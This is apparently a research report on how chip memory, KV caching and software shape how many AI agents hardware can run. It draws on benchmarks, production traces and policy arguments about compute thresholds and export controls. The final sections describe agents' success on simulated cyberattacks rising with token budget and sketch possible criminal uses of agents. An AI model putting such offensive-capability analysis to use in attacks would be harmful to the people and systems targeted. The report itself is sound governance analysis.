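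The recordings cover eight agent programs, including coding and web research. Most tests ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on H100 chips with 94 GB of memory each, using the serving software vLLM. This setup left room for about 213,000 tokens of KV cache. At light loads, decode took 60–98% of the time. The cache filled as the load rose, and for most programs it was nearly full when the system reached its limit. The coding agent levelled off at about 24 simultaneous calls. Its hit rate, the share of its input that came from the cache, fell from 91% at light loads to below 4%.

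The fall occurs because the software deletes KV caches that agents still need. While an agent waits for a tool, its KV cache sits idle in memory. If a new request needs the room, the software deletes the idle cache. When the tool finishes, the agent's next call needs the deleted context, so the chip must prefill all of it again. A shortage of memory capacity therefore increases the demand for FLOP/s. Meanwhile, other agents wait longer for their turn, so their caches sit idle for longer and the software is more likely to delete them too.

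Wang and colleagues measured this shift on the chips themselves. When they raised the load on a general-purpose agent called CUGA from 14.4 to 16.8 tasks per minute, use of the tensor cores, which do the matrix arithmetic, rose by 55%, while use of memory bandwidth fell by 16%. They attribute the extra arithmetic to repeated prefill. With the coding agent, 83% more calls in progress at one point raised output by only 11%. In these tests, busier processors would be a poor indicator that more agents were at work.

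Giving the system more tasks at once can even reduce its throughput. With a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the coding agent's throughput was 38% lower when 200 tasks arrived at once than when 25 did. Throughput for DeerFlow, a web-research agent, rose 35% with more tasks, partly because it reuses almost nothing from the cache and so had little reuse to lose. Its reuse is low because it puts a timestamp at the start of its instructions, so no two calls begin with the same text. Removing the timestamp raised its cache hit rate from under 1% to around 30% at light loads.

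The collapse can outlast its cause. In *Inside the Trap*, Valse and Jannesari (2026) built artificial agent sessions of about 15 turns each. A turn needed 551 tokens of prefill if its cache was still available and about 11,100 if it wasn't. They ran these sessions at loads the system could sustain for hours, then sent 200 extra sessions within a minute. In all 30 runs with a burst, the cache hit rate fell to zero and stayed there for the remaining two hours, while the matching runs without a burst did not collapse. In one set-up, the system recovered from every burst of 40 extra sessions but from none of 60.

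Limiting the number of simultaneous sessions prevented collapse in all 30 runs where Valse and Jannesari imposed the limit from the start. It also rescued all nine systems that had already collapsed, though each paused session then waited between six and ten minutes. Scarce memory therefore reduces the number of agents a competent operator can run at once, and an operator who sets no limit also wastes processor capacity.

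Serving software lets users set how much memory caches can use, so Valse and Jannesari could change capacity alone, which comparisons of chips almost never do. They first replaced an A100 with an H200 but kept the cache at 300,000 tokens. The maximum load rose 2.71-fold when every turn missed the cache, but only 1.63-fold with caching, because the faster chip ran short of cache. At that cache size, caching let the H200 carry at most 1.3 times the load it could carry without cache hits. Doubling the cache to 600,000 tokens raised this to 2.5 times, so memory capacity alone nearly doubled the load that the same processors and bandwidth could carry.

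This is the cleanest evidence for capacity as a proxy, but the agents were simpler than real ones. Their text was random, no two sessions shared any instructions, and the models had only 7–8 billion weights and ran on a single chip. Real agents of the same kind usually start with the same instructions, which stay in the cache because some session is nearly always using them. For this reason, two of the eight programs Wang and colleagues tested kept hit rates of about 61% and 88% under overload, so a fall to zero is a pessimistic case.

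Extra chips relieve the shortage only if each agent's calls return to the chip that holds its cache. With four copies of the smaller model, Wang and colleagues got 3.61 times the output of one copy when they routed calls this way, and 2.26 times when they assigned calls in rotation. A forecaster who multiplies the number of agents one chip can serve by the number of chips is assuming this kind of routing.

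### The H20 against the H100

The H20 is a chip that NVIDIA cut down for China. In a much-repeated comparison, Somala wrote in *Ban the H20* that it delivers 20% more peak tokens per second than the H100 and has 25% less delay between tokens "at low batch sizes". This is striking because the H100's processors are nearly seven times as fast as the H20's. Somala doesn't name the model, the exact batch size or the serving software.

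The first number is plausible for a few users, because decode speed should then scale with memory bandwidth. Somala gives bandwidths of 4.0 TB/s for the H20 and 3.4 TB/s for the H100, a difference of 18%. The second number is harder to explain, because 25% less delay means 33% more speed, well above the difference in bandwidth. The test may have used several chips or particular software.

For a dense model with one byte per weight, and ignoring the caches, the decode formula implies that the H20's arithmetic takes longer than the H100's memory reads once the batch exceeds about 43 requests. Above that size the H100 is faster, and its lead grows until its own processors become the limit. The H20 is therefore better for running a few agents but much worse for serving many users at once. Its advantage at small batches is good evidence that TPP misses something, though not good evidence that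 the H20 has more deployment capacity overall.

Somala also suggested that a chip one generation old might deliver 60–70% of the current generation's inference performance. Benchmarks that use agents and whole racks have since produced very different ratios.

### Agents on whole racks

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test that replays recorded coding sessions and raises the number of agents until the system can no longer serve each one at a set speed. Inputs average about 27,000 tokens and reach 131,000. The median output is about 150 tokens, according to the benchmark's results page, *AA-AgentPerf*. The test adds a realistic delay after each tool call, typically about a second. The company keeps the test sessions private so that vendors can't tune for them.

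In the first results, from June 2026, the systems ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 rack, which links 72 chips, supported 57.5 agents per chip, while the previous-generation H200 supported 1.4. The target was 30 tokens per second for each agent, although Artificial Analysis' own article puts the lowest target at 20. The GB300 supported 41 times as many agents per chip and 24 times as many per megawatt. These differences are much larger than any on the datasheet. By NVIDIA's specifications, a GB300 chip has about twice the memory capacity of an H200, 1.7 times the bandwidth and just under four times the TPP.

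Some of the gap comes from the links between chips. NVIDIA credits the 72-chip network, which lets the software spread a model's experts over the whole rack. Artificial Analysis also found clear gains for racks over single servers, partly because a rack can devote some chips to prefill and others to decode. But part of the gap comes from differences in engineering effort. NVIDIA submitted the set-up for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis had to build its own for the H200 and AMD's MI355X, and it cautions that those two set-ups may have more room for improvement. A number like 41 therefore compares two systems as their operators had tuned them in June 2026, and it probably overstates the difference in hardware.

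The newest comparison is between the GB300 and its successor, Rubin. In November 2026, the industry group MLCommons added agent sessions to its MLPerf benchmarks under the name Endpoints. NVIDIA (2026) published these results for Kimi K3, a large open model, with each user receiving at least 50 tokens per second on average. The Rubin figures are provisional.

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
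| Requests served at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Power | 101 kW | 60 kW |

Rubin produced 28 times as many tokens per chip as the GB300 and 11 times as many per kilowatt, though its bandwidth and TPP are each only about 2.4 times as high. Both chips have 288 GB of memory, so memory capacity per chip can't explain any of the gap. Because the other specifications rose together, the result doesn't show which of them was responsible.

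Other tests of the same two generations used nearly the same hardware but set different requirements, and they gave different ratios. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported that a 72-chip Rubin system was 95% faster than the GB300 in the older MLPerf tests, which send separate requests. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported NVIDIA's own measurement of up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt on coding agents.

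### Why a minimum speed matters so much

A chip with double the specifications can serve far more than double the agents. At 50 tokens per second, for example, each decode step has to finish in 20 milliseconds. Suppose an older system needs 19 milliseconds to read the weights and pass messages between chips, however many agents it serves. That leaves 1 millisecond for reading the agents' caches. A system twice as fast at everything spends 9.5 milliseconds on that fixed work, which leaves 10.5, and it reads each cache in half the time. It can therefore serve 21 times as many agents, provided their caches fit in memory.

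If the agents need only 10 tokens per second, each step may take 100 milliseconds. That leaves 81 milliseconds for caches on the older system and 90.5 on the newer one, and the advantage shrinks to 2.2 times. The GB300 in the MLPerf test seems to have been near its top speed, since it served only one request per chip. It was also running faster than the test required, so a run closer to 50 tokens per second would probably have served more users and narrowed the gap. When NVIDIA compared the two generations on three models with the same number of users, Rubin was three to five times as fast.

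A control that imposes a seemingly modest difference in hardware specifications could therefore remove most of an actor's capacity to run fast agents while hardly affecting its capacity to run slow ones. Forecasters also need to know how fast the agents must run before they estimate how many a given number of chips can support. The current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes plotting total throughput against the speed each agent receives, which is more useful for this than a single number.

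Comparing throughput figures requires checking which tokens each benchmark counts. Artificial Analysis, for example, includes input tokens read from the cache, which require almost no arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* reports 1,622 tokens per second per chip for AMD's MI355X at 50 tokens per second per user, while MLPerf reports 1,294 for Rubin, a newer chip. The two benchmarks replay different sessions and may not count the same tokens, so these figures can't show which chip is faster.

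### What software adds

Software can change results as much as a new generation of chips does. NVIDIA's *Agentic Coding Throughput Stack* describes a test on fixed hardware, 24 GB200 chips (the GB300's predecessor), running Kimi K2.5 on a recorded coding workload with contexts of about 200,000 tokens. Starting from plain serving, the engineers sent each call to the chips that held its cache, added speculative decoding, split prefill from decode and moved idle caches to cheaper memory. Together these changes roughly tripled throughput per chip. Several of them reduce how often the system has to delete a cache or read it again, so some of the gain comes from better use of the existing memory capacity.

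*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced an open benchmark of coding agents that runs continuously on more than 1,000 chips, including GB300 and GB200 racks, the MI355X and the H200. Programmers had already made more than 70 changes to serving software to improve results on the benchmark. Its chip rankings will therefore go out of date quickly, and forecasters should expect the same stock of chips to support more agents a year later.

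Software tuning is also uneven across chips. In the same benchmark, AMD's MI355X beat the GB300 rack at some speeds on Kimi K3, despite its smaller network of linked chips. NVIDIA's Hopper generation (including the H100, H200 and H20) did poorly. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes Hopper's result to a lack of the specially tuned code that Kimi K3 needs on those chips. Hopper had run DeepSeek-R1 well for years because engineers kept working on that model.

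This bias matters for export controls because benchmarks comparing old and new chips will tend to understate what a restricted buyer can do with the old ones. Western companies with newer chips have little reason to write such code for Hopper, so Hopper scores badly in their benchmarks, but a Chinese company that can't buy anything newer has a strong reason to write it.

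## Measurements of real agent traffic

A benchmark replays sessions that its makers selected. Companies that run agents for customers can record ordinary use, including how long contexts get, whether an agent's cache is still in memory when it is needed, and how long chips hold data for idle agents. Several groups published such recordings in 2026.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected the logs of 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily work. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covered a far larger sample, from GitHub Copilot's coding agent in the United States. Two other studies go beyond coding. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analysed four services in Microsoft 365, an office software suite. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*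 (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined an agent platform that Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, runs on more than 10,000 GPUs.

| Recording | Period | Size | Input tokens from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents (Zhu and colleagues) | September 2025 to June 2026 | 4,265 sessions, 357,000 model calls | 95.7% |
| GitHub Copilot (Liu and colleagues) | First week of June 2026 | 13.5 million sessions, 761 million calls | 90% during a user's request, 55% at the start of the next |
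| Microsoft Deep Research (Arya and colleagues) | Eight days in June 2026 | 691,000 sessions, 17 million calls | 80% |
| Microsoft Enterprise Chat (Arya and colleagues) | 24 hours in July 2026 | 13.2 million sessions, 104 million calls | 27% |
| Ant Group's agents (Zheng and colleagues) | Two weeks | 948,000 sessions, 11.7 million calls | 98.1% for the median call |

### How long a cache stays useful

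In the developers' logs, a typical model call read about 119,000 input tokens from the cache, added 875 new ones and produced 214 output tokens. The cache supplied 97.5% of the input for calls triggered by a tool result and 84.4% for calls triggered by a human message. The share was lower after human messages because people stop to read and think, and the provider may delete the cache in the meantime. Cache misses began to appear after pauses of about five minutes, and after an hour almost every call missed.

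Other events can empty the cache too. On Copilot, switching to a different model mid-session cut the hit rate to 8%, since one model can't use another's cache. Compaction, in which the software replaces a long context with a summary, had a similar effect. It occurred in only 7.8% of sessions but affected 44% of all tokens. Routing also affected cache use in Microsoft's Deep Research. The cache supplied 89% of the input on average when consecutive calls went to the same installation of a model, but 29% when the next call went to another installation of the same model in the same region.

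### What the cache saves

The developers' sessions sent 54.90 billion input tokens, of which the chips prefilled 2.34 billion. Without a cache, the chips would have prefilled 23 times as many. If every session had used a model with 37 billion active weights, like DeepSeek-V3, then by the prefill formula one H200 at its peak 8-bit speed would need 24 days for all the input and one day for the part that missed the cache. The arithmetic for the 187 million output tokens would take about two hours.

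The formula leaves out attention, which benefits less from the cache because the chip must still compare every new token with the whole context. For a call of typical size, the cache reduces the arithmetic for attention about 69-fold and the rest 137-fold.

A forecaster who ignored the cache would therefore overestimate these agents' need for FLOP/s by a factor of about 20. Even with the cache, prefill requires about 12 times as much arithmetic as decode, though decode usually takes longer. Prefill also comes in bursts. Fewer than a tenth of calls added 10,000 tokens or more, but those calls accounted for over 70% of the tokens that the chips had to prefill.

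Only 19% of these prefilled tokens were new to the session. The rest had been processed before but had dropped out of the cache or never entered it. Keeping caches for longer would avoid much of this repetition but take more memory. Zhu and colleagues calculated the trade-off from the pauses in their logs, assuming for simplicity that a cache stays intact until a time limit and is then deleted.

| Time limit for idle caches | Input from the cache | Memory for idle caches, relative to caches in use | Tokens prefilled per new token |
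|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 0.74 | 18.9 |
| 5 minutes | about 94% | about 1.9 | 7.4 |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 5.07 | 1.8 |

Keeping idle caches for up to an hour instead of a minute multiplies the memory they need by seven and cuts prefill by a factor of ten. Memory capacity can thus substitute for processing speed, which helps owners of chips like the H20, which have slow processors relative to their memory. An operator with fast processors and little memory can do the reverse, deleting caches early and repeating the prefill. If a control restricts only memory or only processing speed, operators can compensate with the other.

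### Agents that reuse little

Cache reuse varies widely between workloads. *The Storage View of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 workloads from 11 sets of traces and calculated the share of input that a cache with unlimited memory could supply. This share ranged from 99% for a simulated telecoms support agent to 20% for Open Deep Research, an open-source program that answers questions by searching the web.

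Open Deep Research makes about 40 model calls per task. A supervising agent divides the question among helpers, so the calls fall into roughly 33 separate contexts. These contexts average 1.2 calls each, so most have no later call that could use the cache.

Microsoft's Deep Research does a similar job with 80% reuse. One class of large models carries the main context through the session and accounts for 67% of the context that the service's calls use. How a program divides its work therefore seems to affect reuse more than the kind of task does. The 20% figure comes from only 50 tasks with a small model, so it doesn't show how common such programs are. Still, an operator who gave the work to many short-lived helpers would need more FLOP/s for prefill, and less memory for waiting agents, than the coding traces suggest.

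### Live agents and busy processors

An agent waiting for a tool occupies memory but needs no computation from the AI chip, so a thousand live agents can put a heavy computing load on the chips or almost none.

In the developers' logs, tools took 60% of the time between a user's message and the final answer, and the model took 41%, with a little overlap. Over a whole session, including the hours when people read, thought or left it open, the model was running 3.3% of the time.

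In May 2026, Yuan and colleagues found a very different split on benchmarks, with the model taking 71–98% of the running time. Much of the difference probably comes from a few very slow tool calls in real work. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of the developers' tool calls but 85% of their total tool time.

Paused agents can hold most of the cache memory. Chen and colleagues estimated that, with 100 sessions live at once, paused sessions would hold 27% of the sessions' own cache memory for a group of benchmark agents, 73% for the developers' coding agents and 96% for a chat service.

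Microsoft's Deep Research had up to 11,358 live sessions at once. If each session kept its largest cache from its first call to its last, the caches would fill 502 TB, the memory of about 1,700 Rubin GPUs. But a model would be running for only 5.6% of the time the system held those caches. At that average, about 640 of the sessions would need a processor at any moment.

The 502 TB is an estimate because Microsoft's models are confidential. Arya and colleagues assumed the cache size of Llama 2 70B, an older open model, at 16-bit precision. The total would be about 105 TB with a cache as compact as DeepSeek-R1's.

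Power consumption can also be a misleading guide to agent traffic. On weekday nights, calls to Ant Group's agents fell to 18% of their daytime level, but GPU power stayed at about 80% of its peak. The power readings cover the whole cluster while the calls are a sample, so other work may explain part of the gap. The number of GPUs assigned to a model is no better a guide to its traffic. Two models on the platform each received about 9% of the calls, but one typically occupied 13 times as many GPUs as the other.

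### Production traffic with too little memory

Holding every cache for a whole session is wasteful. Deleting caches after an hour without use would cut Deep Research's requirement from 502 to 141 TB, while raising the share of calls that must rebuild their entire context only from 4.07% to 4.53%. A one-minute limit would raise that share to 14.1%.

Arya and colleagues then tested a memory shortage by replaying Deep Research's busiest hour (176,007 calls) with 4.7 TB of memory, a tenth of the 47 TB needed to keep every cache. They did the same for two other services and compared three ways of making room. The first deletes the cache that has gone unused for longest. The second deletes the one whose next use is furthest away, which requires knowing future calls. The third compresses the longest-unused caches to 4 bits per number and deletes them only if that doesn't free enough space.

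| Share of calls that rebuild their whole context | Delete longest unused | Delete with perfect foresight | Compress to 4 bits | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 62.9% | 31.1% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Enterprise Chat | 40.7% | 28.4% | 22.5% | 16.4% |
| Enterprise Assistant | 12.6% | 11.9% | 11.1% | 10.8% |

The shortage affected Deep Research the most and barely affected the Enterprise Assistant, where at least half of sessions are a single call. A limit on memory capacity would likewise mainly affect long-running agents.

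Compression recovered most of Deep Research's loss because a 4-bit copy takes a quarter of the space, which is almost like having four times the memory. The replay does not account for the slight loss of output quality that compression may cause, or for the extra data the compressed format needs, which would raise the 13.6% to between 15% and 19%. Even so, good engineers could use software to undo much of the effect of a memory limit.

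The replay also treats all the chips' memory as one pool. If each cache stayed with the installation that created it, 20.2% of Deep Research's calls would have to rebuild their context even with unlimited memory. Those calls would benefit from better routing but not from more HBM.

### Caches in ordinary memory and on flash

Operators can also move a waiting agent's cache out of HBM into the server's ordinary memory or onto solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data in flash. *HBF Sucks?* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice and gives DeepSeek's commercial service as an example. In the Deep Research replay, adding ordinary memory equal to the HBM capacity cut the share of rebuilt contexts to 9.5%, and adding twice that amount cut it to 5.6%, close to the minimum. Both results rely on 4-bit copies.

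Restoring a cache doesn't require especially fast storage. Arya and colleagues estimate that fetching a cache is faster than recomputing it once storage can read about 1 GB/s, although faster processors raise that threshold. By the 30th call of a Deep Research session, the median context is 68,000 tokens, which takes up about 22 GB of cache under their assumptions. In the smallest eight-GPU server that Li and colleagues modelled, the SSDs read 55 GB/s and could restore this cache in 0.4 seconds.

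SSDs are much too slow for decode, which rereads the cache for every token. The HBM of the eight H100s in that server together delivers 24 TB/s, more than 100 times as much as the fastest SSDs in the study. Cheap SSD storage therefore increases the number of agents that can be live, but not the number that can generate tokens at the same time. An operator under an HBM limit could still store the caches of thousands of paused agents on ordinary drives.

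In simulations by Li and colleagues, moving these caches from SSDs to high-bandwidth flash, which would sit beside the processor, made average response times 2 to 5.5 times as long. The simulations used four two-hour recordings from a production service for Alibaba's Qwen models. Responses slowed mainly because the flash takes space that HBM would otherwise occupy. An H100 redesigned around the first planned generation of the flash would have 48 GB of working memory at 1.3 TB/s, instead of 96 GB at 3.0 TB/s.

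The service also wrote more data to the flash than it read back. In the simulation, this forced the stacks to slow down to avoid overheating and wore them out sooner than SSDs. But reuse in these recordings never exceeded 47%, and flash might be better suited to caches that agents read many times. For now, the simulation suggests that a chipmaker without access to HBM could not simply use flash in its place for KV caches.

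### Processors and memory for tools

Tools run mostly on central processing units (CPUs) and ordinary memory, which none of the four measures covers. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten agent applications, including coding, web browsing and office work. In five of them, tools and their environments took either most of the total time or about as much time as the model. The slowest component changed with the request, the model and the arrangement of the servers, so CPUs do not become the bottleneck at any fixed ratio of CPUs to AI chips.

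As a rough rule, once tools take longer than the model, a faster AI chip would speed up an agent less than faster tools would. In the developers' agents, tools already took longer. If their models ran four times as fast and nothing else changed, tools would take about 85% of the time and each request would take only 30% less time. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues found that the model took 96–98% of the time on DABStep, a set of data-analysis tasks, so a faster chip would shorten nearly the whole task. Tool time is only an upper limit on CPU work, because a tool may be waiting for a website, a person or another agent.

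Agents can also need a lot of memory. They usually run commands in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. Chang and colleagues measured memory peaks of 28 GB per session. In Artificial Analysis' benchmark, one GB300 chip supported about 57 agents. If they all reached that peak at once, they would need 1.6 TB of ordinary memory, more than five times the chip's own 288 GB. That is unlikely, and moving idle data out of memory cut use by a factor of 4.6 in one of Chang and colleagues' experiments.

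A forecaster who counts only AI chips could therefore overestimate how many agents a data centre can run. But CPUs and ordinary memory would be a poor basis for export limits, because nearly all other computing depends on them.

Some of the load on both kinds of processor is wasted. On Copilot, tools failed during 9% of user requests, and the resulting retries multiplied the computation by up to four. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, a model running without reasoning attempted 2,757 file edits and failed at 95% of them, and one of its tasks ran for 786 turns. Token or call counts can therefore greatly overstate how much work agents get done.

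### How much of inference is agentic

The share of model calls that count as agentic depends heavily on the definition. Microsoft's recordings of two of its services can be compared if they cover similar shares of each service's traffic. Deep Research, which was built as an agent, made about 2 million model calls a day and Enterprise Chat made 104 million, so Deep Research accounted for only 2% of the total. But Enterprise Chat also uses tools, and its software made 60% of its calls without a new message from the user. If all of those calls count as agentic too, the agentic share across both services is about 60%.

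The proportion is higher among coding agents. On Copilot, the agent initiated 87% of calls itself. *CacheWise* (2026), which recorded developers using Claude Code on open-source projects, found orders of magnitude more model calls per session than in earlier recordings of other workloads. A fairly small number of agent users can therefore generate a large share of a provider's calls.

The evidence for the wider market is indirect. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. The share of tokens going through reasoning models has risen steadily since early 2025. The study treats this as one sign of a shift towards agents, along with tool calls, longer inputs and programming use. But reasoning models also answer single questions, so their share does not measure agent traffic.

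Arya and colleagues estimate that holding the caches of every live Enterprise Chat session would take 9,749 TB, 19 times as much as for Deep Research. Chat sessions are smaller than Deep Research sessions, but about 349,000 of them are live at once. High memory use is therefore weak evidence that someone is running agents.

### Autonomous agents and misuse

These recordings come mostly from office workers and programmers using commercial products, often with a person reading the results. The Copilot and Microsoft data exclude the text of prompts and answers, so we can't tell from them whether any of the use was harmful.

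Agents working without human pauses would need about twelve times as much processing per live session. The developers' agents ran the model for 41% of the time they spent on requests, but for only 3.3% of a session's life. A chip that can hold a hundred occasionally active coding sessions may therefore be able to run far fewer autonomous agents. Caches would also expire less often, which would reduce prefill. Zhu and colleagues estimate that keeping caches through every human pause would remove up to 46% of it.

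On Ant Group's platform, software started 36% of tasks, spread fairly evenly over the day. These tasks were smaller than the ones people started, with a median input of 27,400 tokens per call versus 52,000 and a median duration of 8 seconds versus 21. Most of the recurring ones belonged to groups that repeated at least every half hour. This looks more like routine checking than agents doing research for days.

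The heaviest sessions may be a better guide to such agents than typical ones. On the same platform, 14% of sessions accounted for 92% of newly prefilled tokens and 86% of output. They also accounted for 98.5% of the total when context length is multiplied by the time the context stayed live. A forecast based on the median session would miss nearly all of this demand.

Criminal use could differ from paid coding work. An AI phone fraud operation would have thousands of short contexts, nearly all active, and would need few tools. Agents breaking into networks might wait hours for a scan to finish, and some of their commands would run on the victims' computers instead of the attackers' CPUs. Thieves running a stolen model might lack the provider's software for storing caches and routing calls. They could then have much lower cache hit rates than these companies and need more FLOP/s to run the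 same number of agents.

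## Studies linking inference capacity to harm

Extra deployment capacity is dangerous only if agents can cause harm and if running more of them, running them faster or giving them more tokens lets them cause more. The evidence on these conditions is much thinner than that on how chips run models, and it comes mainly from policy arguments, tests on simulated attacks and estimates of what past crimes would have required.

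### Training-compute thresholds and Ord's argument

Laws that single out risky models mostly do so by the amount of compute used to train them. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it on taking office. California's SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, together with a revenue test. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using such thresholds to pick out models for closer scrutiny, because training compute is only a rough measure of how harmful a model is.

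Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this approach could break down. A finished model often does better if it can reason for longer, try several answers or check its work, and all of that is inference. Ord offered a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

*effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference*

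By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with 2.8 orders of magnitude more compute, or almost 10²⁷ FLOP. Its actual training compute would still be below every threshold above. Ord pointed out that adding inference to the thresholds would be awkward, because they are meant to regulate dangerous objects, while the amount of inference depends on how somebody uses the object.

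If Ord is right, a stock of chips limits both how capable each agent can be and how many can run, so an operator has to trade one against the other. When each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Stealing a model then becomes less attractive to anyone who wants to use it widely, because the thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run it. That cost would matter little to someone who needs only a few very good answers, for instance about how to obtain a biological weapon, and with enough inference, more models would be good enough to provide them.

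Ord separately considers inference used during training. A developer can let a model think at length, train a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055, which is professional strength, without it. A language model improved this way would be capable without much inference at deployment, so the improvement would not reduce the number of copies a given stock of chips could run.

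EU law counts this kind of inference because its total includes all compute used to improve a model before deployment, such as by generating synthetic training data. But the duties apply only once the model goes on the EU market, so a company could use a much stronger model internally without outsiders knowing. Ord noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had yet been seen using the method successfully on language models.

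That comment comes from *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a later version of the argument written for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Ord is noticeably milder about thresholds in this version, writing that inference scaling complicates them. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so they will probably remain the most capable. Ord also notes that the EU's code of practice already directs developers to account for inference when they assess a model.

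*The Inference Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes three weaknesses in rules that focus on training. The "threshold decoupling gap" is the problem Ord raised. The "evaluation staleness gap" arises because safety tests before release use a fixed inference budget, so they miss what the model can do with a larger one. The "reasoning opacity gap" arises because auditors can't check reasoning that a developer hides, and visible reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Hardware measures could help with the first two gaps, which concern amounts of computation, but not with the third, because they provide no information about a model's reasoning.

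### How far inference can replace training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a particular interest in whether Ord is right because its technical governance team has proposed an international agreement to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and cheap inference could undermine it. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) examined the question in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* during a fellowship with the team, though the conclusions are not necessarily MIRI's.

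The analysis combines public benchmark results with estimates of each model's training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Models trained with less compute are also usually smaller and do less arithmetic per token, so the increase in inference compute may be smaller still.

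Ord's rule gives the same exchange rate of 1.4, because 1 ÷ 0.7 is 1.43, so the disagreement is over how far inference can replace training. At that rate, replacing the three orders of magnitude of training compute between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ would take about 16,000 times as much inference. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising past a certain number of tokens in every period, and that models with more training scored higher at any token budget. A weakly trained model would then stop improving long before it caught up. However, the token budget at which scores stopped rising has grown over time on most of the benchmarks.

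This is a poor guide to agents because the benchmarks are mostly exam questions and the analysis doesn't cover making repeated attempts and keeping those that pass a check, as an agent trying to break into a computer naturally would. The curves also join different models at different budgets, so some of the flattening may reflect which models use the most tokens. Ruiloba Portilla takes the use of inference in training more seriously. The cost of running one broad set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, which makes it much cheaper to produce high-quality reasoning to train on.

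### The same model with more tokens

A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and changes only its token budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this for cyberattacks in controlled environments. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, raised the limit to 50 million tokens per attempt. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models from before November 2025 gained less.

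*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. The cyber tests included 71 "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the agent must find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness, and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a network.

| Test | Largest budget, in tokens | Effect of more tokens |
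|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | 50 million | All ten models still improving at the limit |
| The Last Ones | 100 million | Three of five models still improving at the limit |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 10 million | 11.7 points above the usual 1 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 11.9 points above the usual 64,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 1.3 points above the usual maximum of 7.3 million |
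| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 30 million | 0.3 points above the usual maximum of 16 million |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 10 million | 0.3 points above the usual 16,000 |

A model counted as still improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low threshold. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, both levelled off, apparently because Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. The shape of these curves is uncertain because they come from a single scenario with five runs per model.

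AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, an exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens also increased the length of the cyber tasks that the leading models could complete 80% of the time, from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14. AISI still uses the 2.5 million limit for its regular trend estimates, because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate the task length.

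METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents on long tasks, says a common alternative is to raise the limit until the score levels off and report that score. It warns that this number is not well defined if the score never levels off, and the scores of most models tested on AISI's cyber tasks had not levelled off. Not all autonomous work may follow this pattern. AISI mentions METR results suggesting that some software engineering tasks do not keep benefiting from very large budgets.

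The gains seem to be largest where an agent can tell whether it has succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues told the models when they had solved a cyber task, and real attackers often have the same information. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out that an intruder who has gained access or decrypted a message usually knows it at once.

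### What 50 million tokens require

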